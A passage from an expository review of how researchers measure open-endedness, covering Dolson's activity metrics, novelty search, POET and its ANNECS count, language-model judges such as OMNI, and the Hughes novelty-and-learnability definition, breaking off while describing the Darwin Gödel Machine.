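Dolson and colleagues tested the metrics on two systems whose behaviour they already understood. The first was the NK landscape, a standard model in which each genome is a row of N bits and the effect of each bit on fitness depends on K others. Their baseline had 20 bits, K = 3 and a population of 200. They varied the settings and expressed the largest effects in standard deviations of the baseline.

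Change was close to zero at the end of the baseline runs, as expected for a population that has settled on a solution. Doubling the mutation rate raised it by 0.80 standard deviations. Fitness sharing, which penalises genomes for resembling one another, raised it by 0.63 but didn't increase novelty, presumably because the population kept returning to genomes it had already found. Fitness sharing was also the only treatment that clearly increased ecology, by 0.91. Complexity reached its limit of 20 sites in most treatments and rose much higher when genomes had 100 bits.

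The second system was Avida, in which self-copying programs compete for space. Dolson and colleagues ran it 30 times at each of three population sizes in two environments. One environment rewarded only efficient copying, and complexity there rose quickly, then fell and levelled off as evolution simplified the programs. The other also rewarded programs for performing logic operations, and complexity was still rising when the runs ended. Change and novelty were almost identical in Avida, which suggests that its programs rarely returned to earlier forms.

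The researchers chose systems whose behaviour they could predict, so these results show that the metrics respond as expected to known differences, but not that they would detect an unfamiliar kind of innovation.

### Lineages that last by luck

The filter is open to Channon's objection that components can persist by luck. Even in a population without selection, one individual will eventually become the ancestor of everyone alive by chance. Dolson and colleagues give the median time for this as 2N generations in a well-mixed asexual population of N individuals. Their NK experiments used a filter of N generations, so a neutral population of 200 would usually still have had several lineages when the filter ended. Selection makes lineages die out sooner, so Dolson and colleagues argue that short filters work well in practice.

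In their own NK experiments, only the treatment with the high mutation rate reliably produced novelty at the end. They attribute this to drift, which preserved new lineages for long enough to pass the filter. The same treatment reduced complexity by 2.6 standard deviations. Measuring novelty alone would therefore have ranked the population that was worst at keeping useful information as the most open-ended.

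Dolson and colleagues acknowledge that the filter doesn't fully remove neutral change, but they see this mainly as an advantage because drift can contribute to evolution. As a result, the metrics can't distinguish bounded adaptive activity, as in Echo's more active runs, from the growing activity that put Geb in class 3b. Component-normalised activity can distinguish them. The toolbox also accepts a shadow run in place of the persistence filter, and its designers suggest researchers may want to use each in turn.

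A persistence filter can also remove too much. In Stringmol, new parasites came mainly from replicators, and separate parasite lineages were short-lived. A filter that required long persistence would probably discard most of them, even though self-scan and the password checks evolved because of them. Testing for meaningful sites would also be difficult. If a researcher disabled self-scan when no parasites were nearby, the string might copy its partners faster, and the test would classify an essential defence as useless.

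### Measuring what stands in the way

Dolson and colleagues originally thought of their metrics as ways to detect barriers that prevent a system from being open-ended. They came to see barriers and hallmarks as two ways of describing the same thing, and wrote about hallmarks in the 2019 paper for simplicity. But the metrics are often more informative as measures of barriers. Zero change means the population has stopped evolving. Change without novelty means it is returning to earlier forms, and a complexity curve that flattens at the length of the genome suggests that the researcher should allow longer genomes.

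Soros used an early version of the framework in this way on Chromaria, a world of coloured circles that must find a region matching their own colours before they can reproduce. In separate experiments, Soros removed the requirement to find a match, the ability of new individuals to create new places to match, and the individuals' control over where they settled. Each removal prevented continuing change and novelty. This is strong evidence that Chromaria needs all three features, and obtaining it did not require predicting what a successful run would produce. But the approach can only test barriers that someone has thought of, so a system that passes every test may still stop producing novelty for an unknown reason.

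## Novelty search: scoring difference in place of progress

The activity statistics and the MODES toolbox measure novelty in systems that select for other things. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) made novelty the reward. Its algorithm, novelty search, lets candidates reproduce if they behave differently from earlier ones, however badly they do at the task. Lehman and Stanley took open-endedness to mean the continual production of novelty, and acknowledged that this drops Bedau and Packard's requirement that the novelties be adaptive.

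### How the score works

Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks that control simulated robots. They used NEAT, an existing method that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. NEAT normally gives each network a fitness score, which measures progress towards a goal, and lets the highest scorers reproduce. Novelty search keeps everything except the score:

1. The program runs each robot and records a behaviour characterisation, the list of numbers that describes what the robot did. In a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where the robot stopped.
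2. The program finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past behaviours. The archive discourages the search from going back to places it has already visited.
3. The novelty score is the mean distance to those k neighbours, ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour to x.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the behaviour enters the archive.
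5. The robots with the highest scores reproduce with mutations, and the cycle starts again.

In the first experiments k was 15. The archive's entry threshold fell by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and rose by 20% if more than four behaviours entered in that time. The program also checked whether a robot had reached the goal, but used the result only to end the run.

Suppose four robots move along a line and stop at 0, 1, 3 and 10. The archive is empty, k is 2, and the goal is at 4.

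| Robot stops at | Distances to its two nearest neighbours | Novelty score | Distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 and 9 | 8 | 6 |

A fitness score would favour the robot at 3 and rank the robot at 10 last. Novelty search ranks the robot at 10 first, but its advantage is temporary. If one of its offspring stops at 11 while the other robots are still in the population, that offspring scores (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5. If another then stops at 12, it scores (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5.

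### Deceptive mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with fitness-based search in two mazes, running each method 40 times. In the easier maze, both methods succeeded every time, but fitness-based search took about three times as many evaluations on average (56,334, against 18,274). In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, fitness-based search in three, and a version that chose parents at random in four.

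The fitness score was higher the closer a robot stopped to the goal, measured in a straight line. The harder maze had dead ends near the goal, and a robot on the correct route had to pass through places with much lower scores. Robots stuck in a dead end therefore outscored robots that had started along the correct route, and selection removed the behaviours that could have led to a solution. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive. Under novelty search, stopping in a dead end no longer scores well once a few robots have done it, and a robot that gets partway along the correct route scores well because few others have been there.

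Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, also tried to evolve a two-legged robot that could walk. The task had no finish line, so the results are distances travelled in 15 simulated seconds. Over 50 runs of each method, the best robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, and those from fitness-based search 2.88 metres. The longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively, and only three of the 50 fitness runs produced a robot that walked more than four metres.

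Walking is deceptive because a robot that starts to swing its legs usually falls over, so a score based on distance gives it no credit for the swing. Novelty search rewards an unfamiliar way of falling, and once earlier robots have fallen in the easy ways, later ones have to stay up longer to do anything new. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a repeating gait, while more than 40% of the fitness runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps.

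The two methods in this comparison differed in the information they used as well as in the reward. Fitness used only the distance travelled, while the behaviour characterisation recorded the robot's position every second. Lehman and Stanley argued that a fitness score could not have used the extra information without favouring a particular style of walking. That is reasonable, but some of novelty search's advantage may still have come from the richer description. The maze experiment is a cleaner comparison because both scores depended only on where the robot stopped.

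### When difference is cheap

Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the harder maze so that robots could wander into the empty area outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only five of 100 runs. A robot could earn a high novelty score by stopping at a new spot in the open, which didn't require steering around walls. Fitness-based search did no better, solving the maze in two of 100 runs.

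Even in a closed maze, novelty search can continue after a robot has reached the goal, producing robots that stop in slightly different places. Lehman and Stanley conceded that a human observer would find these robots underwhelming. Hintze's walkers had the same problem, as their paths kept changing but never became a new kind of behaviour.

The walls helped because they made new stopping places hard to reach. Novelty search therefore depends on matching the behaviour characterisation to the environment, so that a candidate has to learn something useful to differ in the recorded respects. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, tested how much the characterisation matters. In one experiment, each candidate had four points that started in one corner of a 100 by 100 grid, and the only goal was to get the first point to the opposite corner.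 Kistemaker and Whiteson ran each version 70 times, with a limit of two million evaluations per run.

| What the characterisation recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| All four points | 29 of 70 runs failed |
| The first point and two irrelevant ones | 21 of 70 runs failed |
| The first point only | Success after 63,440 evaluations on average |
| The first point, with equally promising squares merged | Success after 27,427 evaluations on average |
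| The first point, with the wrong squares merged | 64 of 70 runs failed |

The last two versions distinguish the same number of behaviours. In the successful one, Kistemaker and Whiteson folded the grid along the diagonal from start to goal, so the program treated the squares (20, 60) and (60, 20) as one. Both are equally far from the goal, so ignoring the difference did not harm the search. In the other version, they folded the grid along the opposite diagonal, which placed the goal on top of the starting corner. A candidate that reached the goal therefore looked as if it had never moved.

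The designer of a behaviour characterisation has to know which features affect success but not how, which is less than the designer of a good fitness score needs to know. Even so, Kistemaker and Whiteson concluded that finding a good characterisation may be as difficult as solving the original problem. *Agent Spaces* (2021) likewise observes that the diversity that novelty search achieves depends on the beliefs of the person who set it up.

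Longer descriptions are not always worse. In the harder maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, a list of 400 numbers, and novelty search still worked as well as before. They credited NEAT, which tries simple networks first and so tends to find orderly behaviours before chaotic ones. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggested another reason: the robot's earlier positions in this maze were highly correlated with its final one, so the extra numbers added little. In the easier maze, where the correlation was lower, recording only the final position worked better than recording eight positions. But in a third, star-shaped maze, recording eight positions worked much better even though the correlation was again fairly low, and Kistemaker and Whiteson could only guess why.

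Long descriptions can also undermine the distance measure. *BR-NS* (2021) points out that, as the number of dimensions grows, the distances from a point to its nearest and furthest neighbours become almost equal for many distributions of points. The mean distance to the nearest neighbours then does little to identify unusual candidates. A large distance also need not reflect a difference that people would care about. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), novelty search with a simple characterisation produced more diverse groups of robots than fitness-based search did, but the extra diversity came from variations on the same patterns of behaviour.

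One response is to use several behaviour characterisations instead of one. *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* presents a system that learns them and looks for diversity within each. The aim is to find patterns that will seem diverse to a future observer whose interests nobody yet knows. The search then depends less on one designer's choice, although somebody still has to design the procedure that learns the characterisations.

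### Requiring a pass mark

Lehman and Stanley borrowed another fix from natural evolution. Organisms live in very different ways, but a lineage continues only if its members reproduce. A search can impose a similar minimal criterion, which a candidate must meet to be kept but gets no further reward for exceeding. In the version that Kistemaker and Whiteson describe, a candidate that fails gets a novelty score of zero. If the robots in the earlier example had to stop no further than 5, the robot at 10 would score zero and the robot at 3 would become the most novel.

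A minimal criterion makes difference harder to achieve but does not favor any particular kind of difference. In two maze tasks, novelty search with a minimal criterion found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or fitness-based search.

The criterion has two drawbacks. A researcher has to define it, usually with the goal in mind, which brings back some of the knowledge that novelty search was meant to do without. Also, if no candidate in the first population meets the criterion, every candidate scores zero and selection is random. The researcher may then have to start with a candidate evolved specifically to meet it.

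A strict criterion can also make the search deceptive again, because the search can't reach a solution if every route to it runs through candidates that fail the criterion. Requiring the two-legged robot to stay upright for five seconds, for example, would have eliminated the early falls from which gaits developed. The designer has to make the criterion strict enough to exclude worthless novelty but loose enough to keep unpromising ancestors, often without knowing what those ancestors look like. POET, the subject of the next section, applies a minimal criterion to newly generated problems.

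A less extreme alternative is to reward usefulness as well as novelty. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (Lorantos and Spector, 2025) does this in Lenia, a simulation in which patterns on a grid can move and hold their shape somewhat like living cells. Lorantos and Spector expected that rewarding exploration alone would produce patterns that explode or fade away, so they ranked patterns on stability as well as on two measures of difference. Over 50 trials of each version, the final populations were 0.91% more varied than those from a version that rewarded only stability. The effect was statistically clear but tiny, perhaps because the underlying algorithm already promoted diversity in both versions.

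### New to the agent, the judge or the field

Anyone who scores the novelty of research ideas also has to choose what to compare them with. Soros and colleagues note that the meaning of novelty varies with who is judging, what they are judging and in which context. For research ideas, at least three comparisons are possible:

| An idea is new to | if it differs from | Evaluators can check this by |
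|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent's own earlier ideas | Measuring distances between ideas |
| The judge | What the judge already knows | Asking reviewers for a score |
| The field | All earlier work | Searching for sources |

A method can be new to the agent but not to the field, or new to the field but not to the agent. Suppose a language model proposes a method that somebody published ten years ago under another name. The method is new to the agent if the model has not proposed it before, and new to any reviewer who missed the old paper, but it is not new to the field. If the model proposes an unpublished method fifty times, the method is new to the field, but only the first proposal is new to the agent.

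Novelty search measures how new a behaviour is to the agent, because it compares the behaviour only with others from the same run. Open-Endedness Bench, covered in a later section, also assesses novelty within a run when it checks for new ideas late in winning runs.

### How often a model repeats itself

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) encountered repetition while building a system to compete with human researchers. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. The model read summaries of related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas for each of seven topics in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Its prompt included the titles of all its previous ideas and an instruction not to repeat them.

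Si and colleagues then used another model to turn each idea into a list of numbers and treated two ideas as duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. Removing duplicates left only about 5% of the ideas, or roughly 200 per topic.

This filter resembles the archive in novelty search, with the list of numbers as the behaviour characterisation. It has the same weakness, because the result depends on how the ideas are described and on the cut-off, which Si and colleagues chose by inspecting pairs of ideas. The 5% shows that asking this model for more ideas was an inefficient way to get different ones, but not that people are less repetitive, since few researchers could write 4,000 different ideas on one topic.

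Using several models may not add much diversity. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 real requests that had many reasonable answers. They found that individual models repeated themselves and that different models gave strikingly similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. These were everyday requests, so the result may not carry over fully to research. But if it does, ten agents running on different models may explore far fewer than ten times as many ideas as one agent, and keeping a separate archive for each agent would not reveal the overlap.

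### What reviewers call novel

Si and colleagues' main experiment measured how novel ideas seemed to expert reviewers. They paid 49 NLP researchers to write one idea each and matched these with the model's ideas on the same topics. The experiment compared three groups of 49 ideas: ideas by people, the model's ideas as ranked by the model, and the model's ideas as ranked by a member of Si's team. 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

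To make the groups comparable, the researchers had every idea follow the same template and used a language model to rewrite them all in the same style. In a small test, experts then identified the AI ideas with 50% accuracy, no better than chance.

Reviewers gave the AI ideas significantly higher scores for novelty and slightly lower scores for feasibility, but the study was too small to establish the difference in feasibility. The novelty result applies to the best of many AI candidates, because the system kept only its top-ranked ideas, while each person submitted a single idea. Each reviewer read only two to seven ideas, so the scores are also weak evidence about repetition.

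In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether the ideas led to better research. They randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 experienced researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. A new group of 58 reviewers assessed the papers and code, again without knowing where each idea had come from. The scores below are all on a scale from 1 to 10.

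| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. This erased the AI ideas' early lead, but the study doesn't establish that they ended up worse. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, no remaining difference between the groups was statistically significant.

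Poor execution is unlikely to explain the drop. Reviewers found both groups similarly faithful to the original ideas and gave their code equal ratings. The people working on AI ideas spent less time, about 94 hours on average compared with 113 for the other group, but they reported knowing their topics slightly better.

A fall in effectiveness scores is easy to understand, since reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work and reviewers of a paper can look at the results. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because Si and colleagues had allowed changes to the experiments but not to the core method, so the methods were as new to the field as before. Stricter reviewing can't fully explain it either, because the human ideas' novelty scores hardly moved. The finished papers may have made the AI ideas' resemblance to existing methods easier to see, or disappointing results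 may have made reviewers less generous. In either case, the earlier scores partly measured how the ideas came across as proposals.

Scores before execution were also poor predictors of scores afterwards. Most correlations were weak, and the one for excitement about AI ideas was moderately negative. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) identifies using experimental results to improve ideas as a challenge that this work left open. An agent that runs its own experiments could do this, unlike a system that only proposes ideas.

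Replacing expert reviewers with a judge model would be cheaper but would not solve the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper from a pair of conference submissions 71.4% of the time. But when it and a human expert each chose 49 of the model's own ideas, only 17 ideas were on both lists. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models' paper reviews focus too much on technical validity, and less on novelty than expert reviews do.

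### Looking for the original

Finding out whether an idea is new to the field requires searching for earlier versions of it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and told them to search for similar existing work rather than give a novelty score.

The experts concluded that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the researchers whose work the documents resembled. These documents did not credit their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching them, presumably because they copied methods rather than wording.

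The change in instructions matters because a reviewer who expects an honest proposal may have no reason to look for a hidden source. Even when reviewers do look, failing to find an original doesn't prove that an idea is new, so the true share of borrowed work could be higher than 24%. Measuring novelty to the field therefore takes a lot of work, especially when an agent produces hundreds of ideas.

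*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* compares the whole distribution of ideas from language models with the distribution in published papers, rather than scoring ideas one at a time. This could reveal that a model keeps returning to a few topics, even if a reviewer would find each idea novel on its own. But a difference from human research would be ambiguous, because a model that had found a neglected and valuable line of work would also depart from the published distribution.

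## POET: counting new problems that get solved

Novelty search can keep finding new behaviour in a maze, but a person has to supply the maze. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), presented an algorithm that generates its own problems and trains agents to solve them in the same run. Because the problems keep changing, the system has no fixed score to improve, so the researchers later proposed counting the new problems it creates and then solves.

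### Courses and walkers

POET's problems are obstacle courses, and its agents are simulated walkers, each with two jointed legs and a small neural network to control them. A walker gains points by moving forward, loses some for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230. A short list of numbers describes each course: stump heights, gap widths, step height, number of steps, and ground roughness.

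A run starts with one flat course and one untrained walker. From then on every course has its own walker, and POET repeats these steps:

1. When a walker scores at least 200, POET may copy its course and randomly change some of the numbers. The new course starts with a copy of the same walker.
2. POET applies a minimal criterion with two limits. It keeps the new course only if the copied walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy to learn from.
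3. POET ranks the remaining courses by novelty, using the same average distance to the nearest neighbours as novelty search, and admits the most novel first. If there are too many courses, the oldest leave.
4. Each walker trains on its own course. The training method tries 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the copies that scored well.
5. At intervals, POET tries every walker on every other course, both as it is and after one training step. If a visitor beats the resident walker, a copy of the visitor takes its place.

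The last step, transfer, helps because a walker can get stuck with a poor gait that is good enough for its own course. In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to move in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up. POET later moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one. Given 3,000 iterations, the upright gait scored 349 and the crouching gait 309. In three runs without transfer, POET never solved a course in the hardest category.

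### What direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained walkers on each from scratch with the same training method, making five attempts per course. The best scores ranged from 13.6 on a course with high stumps to 39.6 on rough ground, far below the pass mark of 230. The walkers had learned to go forward and then stop in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

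A fairer comparison is with a curriculum, in which the walker starts on flat ground and the obstacles grow step by step towards those of the target course. Wang and colleagues gave each curriculum as much training as POET had spent on the target and its direct ancestors. They graded courses by how many of three features (stump height, gap width and roughness) were extreme. The curriculum often succeeded when one feature was extreme but failed when two or three were.

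This is good evidence that POET reached skills that simpler training would have missed, but it doesn't show that POET is the better way to solve a particular course. The comparison used only courses that POET had already solved. The matched budget also left out POET's training on other branches. That training should count, because there is no way to know in advance which branches will be useful.

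### Enhanced POET

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) changed two features of the original algorithm that limited the courses it could generate. The original measured novelty from the numbers describing a course, so someone had to decide beforehand which numbers mattered, as with a behaviour characterisation. Those numbers also allowed only a few types of obstacle, each with a maximum size.

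The new version compares courses by how the walkers perform on them. It runs all current and archived walkers on a course, cuts off very low and very high scores, and replaces the scores with ranks scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two courses is the ordinary straight-line distance between their lists of ranks. Suppose there are three walkers, P, Q and R:

| Course | Scores of P, Q and R | Scaled ranks |
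|---|---|---|
| Flat | 280, 240, 190 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Gentle slope | 250, 200, 150 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Stumps | 70, 110, 210 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The slope is harder than the flat course for all the walkers, but they rank in the same order on both, so the distance between the courses is zero. The stumps reverse the order, so their distance from the flat course is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. R may walk with one leg raised, for example, which wastes energy on flat ground but clears stumps. A course therefore counts as different only if it changes the walkers' ranking. On the original type of course, this method needed 82% more computation than the hand-made measure to produce the same variety, but it doesn't require anyone to describe the obstacles.

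That freed the researchers to use a richer course generator, a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations add neurons and connections, so the ground can become steadily more complex without a list of permitted obstacles.

### The count

To measure progress, Wang and colleagues introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

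- It is neither too hard nor too easy when POET tests it against all the walkers from the run so far, including archived ones.
- The system eventually solves it.

If existing walkers can already complete every new course, the system has stopped producing real challenges and the count stops rising. Impossible courses don't raise the count either. Testing against archived walkers also prevents the count from rising when the population returns to earlier courses, since an archived walker that specialized in the earlier course would find the repeat too easy.

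Wang and colleagues compared five runs of each version. The original POET's count kept pace at first, then levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising almost in a straight line when the runs ended at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Because the count is cumulative, its slope shows how quickly each version was still solving new problems. Wang and colleagues attributed Enhanced POET's slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to train on before they can produce offspring. They did not show the data for this, and the slowdown could also be an early sign that the system was running out of new courses.

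### What the count depends on

The plateau in the original version shows how much the count depends on the course generator. Wang and colleagues attributed the plateau to the small set of obstacles, which is plausible because the new way of comparing courses had not produced more variety with the old obstacles. The richer generator still produces only ground for the same body to walk over, so Enhanced POET will never invent a river or a rival walker. Wang and colleagues expected Enhanced POET's count to level off too, once no new courses remained that were physically possible to cross. They described the algorithm itself as "arguably unbounded", but no experiment on obstacle courses can confirm that.

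The count also depends on which agents try the courses. POET's walkers are specialists. When Wang and colleagues tried the walkers from one run on its first 80 courses, each walker did well mainly on its own course, and later walkers often failed on earlier courses. Suppose one walker can clear stumps and another can jump gaps. A course with a few of each may be moderately hard for both and so add to the count, but a walker with both skills would find it trivial. A population that generalises badly could therefore have a higher count than one that generalises well. Two systems' counts are comparable only if the same agents, or very similar ones, try the courses.

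A deeper difficulty is that POET produces both the problems and the solutions. If it generated combination locks instead of courses, gave partial credit for each correct digit, and occasionally made the codes longer, the count would rise for as long as the computer ran. An agent trained on one lock would get some digits of the next right by chance, so the new lock would be neither too hard nor too easy. The agents' ranking would change at random from lock to lock, making every lock look novel. Training would eventually find each code, but the agents would learn nothing except the codes.

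Wang and colleagues made one check from outside the system. They took 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs and tried to solve them with two standard training algorithms, both directly and by starting on flat terrain and gradually making it harder. The algorithms solved many of the early courses but did much worse on the middle and late ones. The locks would probably fail this check, because an untrained agent could learn any code directly. The check gives better evidence of accumulated skill than the count does, but it covers only a few courses and takes far more work. It also measures only how difficult a course is, not whether it is worth solving.

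### Asking a model what is interesting

One response is to let a trained model judge which problems are worth solving. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) starts from a common method that picks tasks on which an agent's success rate is changing. This avoids tasks that are impossible or already mastered, but an agent can keep making progress forever on trivial variations, such as slightly new arrangements of silverware. Zhang and colleagues thought that every formula for interestingness would eventually reward something silly, so they used a language model as the judge, because it had been trained on a great deal of what people write about what interests and bores them.

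They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They labelled 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or ten pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks on which the agent always failed. They gave GPT-3 a list of the tasks the agent could do, and it predicted which others people would find interesting. If it classed a task as uninteresting, the program made that task a thousand times less likely to come up. The table gives median results over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at it at least 20% of the time.

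| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks | All tasks learned, excluding the impossible ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 10% | 4 |
| By recent progress | 9 | 52% | 55 |
| By recent progress and GPT-3's judgement | 14 | 78% | 82 |

Agents that concentrated on the interesting tasks also learned more of the boring ones, presumably because the skills overlap. GPT-3's choices worked almost as well as the researchers' own labels. But the researchers had decided what was interesting, and the boring tasks were obvious repetitions or, in further tests, combinations of other tasks or the same tasks in different words. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise redundancy, which would be enough to reject most of the combination locks. It provides little evidence of whether a model would recognise an important problem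 of an unfamiliar kind.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used language models to remove the fixed course generator as well. A model reads a sample of past successes and failures and proposes a task, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. A model then writes code for the simulated world and the reward. Next, a model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. Otherwise, an agent trains on the task, and an automatic detector decides whether the agent has succeeded.

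In principle this system could create any task that a computer can simulate, but the version that Faldor and colleagues built used only one physics simulator and a robot with six actions. It also has a new form of POET's circularity. Models propose the problem, define success and decide whether the problem was worth posing, so nothing in the loop will expose any blind spot they share.

Researchers have applied the same idea to artificial life. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) describes a search in which a model trained on images and text evaluates videos of simulations. It can look for a simulation that matches a description, one that keeps producing novelty over time, or a collection of simulations that differ from one another. The search worked on several well-known systems, including Lenia, and found cellular automata (grids of cells that update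 by a fixed rule) that the paper calls open-ended. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a later system in which a second model also proposes the next target.

A judge of this kind spares researchers from having to name the components beforehand, the problem that troubled Bedau and colleagues. But that choice now depends on the model's training data, which is harder to inspect than a list of genes. The model also judges how a simulation looks, and a pattern can look new without anything in it adapting.

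### Surprising but learnable

If significance depends on who is judging, a definition can include the judge explicitly. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer. The observer watches a sequence of outputs and keeps improving a model that predicts later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs, and E for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

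- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later output T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that, if the observer stopped learning now, a more surprising output would always come later. Learnability means that seeing more of the past always makes a given output easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues illustrate both with a student who reads another laboratory's papers in order. Someone who had read only the early papers would be baffled by later ones, but each paper prepares the student for the next.

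Random noise does not qualify as open-ended. An observer watching television static can at first learn how often each brightness occurs, but after that every picture is equally unpredictable, so none is more surprising than the last. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, the observer may keep being surprised, but earlier channels don't help predict later ones, so the sequence isn't learnable.

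The definition can still admit noise in disguise. Suppose one system prints a single random digit at each step, and another prints a growing list, repeating all its earlier digits and adding one random digit at the end. An observer who knows that all ten digits are equally likely has an error of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for each unknown digit. The errors on outputs 4, 5 and 6 are then:

| Outputs seen so far | Single digit | Growing list |
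|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 10.0, 13.3, 16.6 |
| 2 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 6.6, 10.0, 13.3 |
| 3 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 3.3, 6.6, 10.0 |

For the growing list, the error rises along each row and falls down each column, so the list meets both conditions for any observer with enough memory, even though it contains only random digits. Hughes and colleagues can answer this, because they treat interestingness as the observer's choice of what to count as an error. Someone who doesn't care about the digits can use an error measure that ignores them. That answer excludes the list, but it relies on the observer's taste, which the formula was supposed to make precise.

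### Whose judgement

Hughes and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be novel but incomprehensible to a mouse, instructive to an engineering student, and already familiar to an alien with vastly more knowledge. They argue that the claim becomes objective once someone fixes the observer, because anyone can then measure that observer's predictions. They also require the error measure to be chosen without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's outputs, invent more interesting ones and credit the system with them.

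Using a fixed error measure brings back part of Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection. Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree with them and think open-endedness can be quantified. Their observer learns, so it is more flexible than a count of components chosen in advance. But it will never register a novelty that consists only of features the error measure ignores. For example, an observer tracking only string lengths in Stringmol could learn for two million steps without detecting a password check.

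For AI research, Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers, and they suggest measuring open-endedness with people's ratings, language models or a learning algorithm, which can disagree. If a language model is the judge, the result shows what is novel and learnable to that model. It is evidence about people only if someone has compared the model with people on similar material. OMNI's comparison with the researchers' labels was such a check, though an easy one.

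In OMNI-EPIC, the judge selects which tasks enter the archive, so an archive full of tasks that it rates as interesting is no evidence of success. Hughes and colleagues call such a judge, whose feedback steers the system, a proxy observer. An evaluator would need a separate judge that had no part in the selection.

A human observer can also fall behind. Once people can no longer learn from a system's outputs, the system stops being open-ended for them, even if it continues to make discoveries. Hughes and colleagues regard this as a safety problem, since people can't guide what they don't understand. It also makes a low score ambiguous. The system may have stopped producing anything novel, or its outputs may be unlearnable, either because they are noise or because the observer can no longer understand them, as happened to Channon with Geb's agents. Anyone using the definition should therefore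 report novelty and learnability separately.

### An archive with a fixed target

Many systems that take ideas from open-endedness still select by an ordinary score. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. The agent edits the software around its language model, such as its tools and workflow, while the model stays the same.

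The run starts with one agent in an archive. At each iteration, the program picks a parent, favouring agents with high benchmark scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The program tests the new agent on coding tasks and applies a minimal criterion, archiving the agent if it runs and can still edit code. Every archived agent keeps some chance of becoming a parent, however badly it scores.

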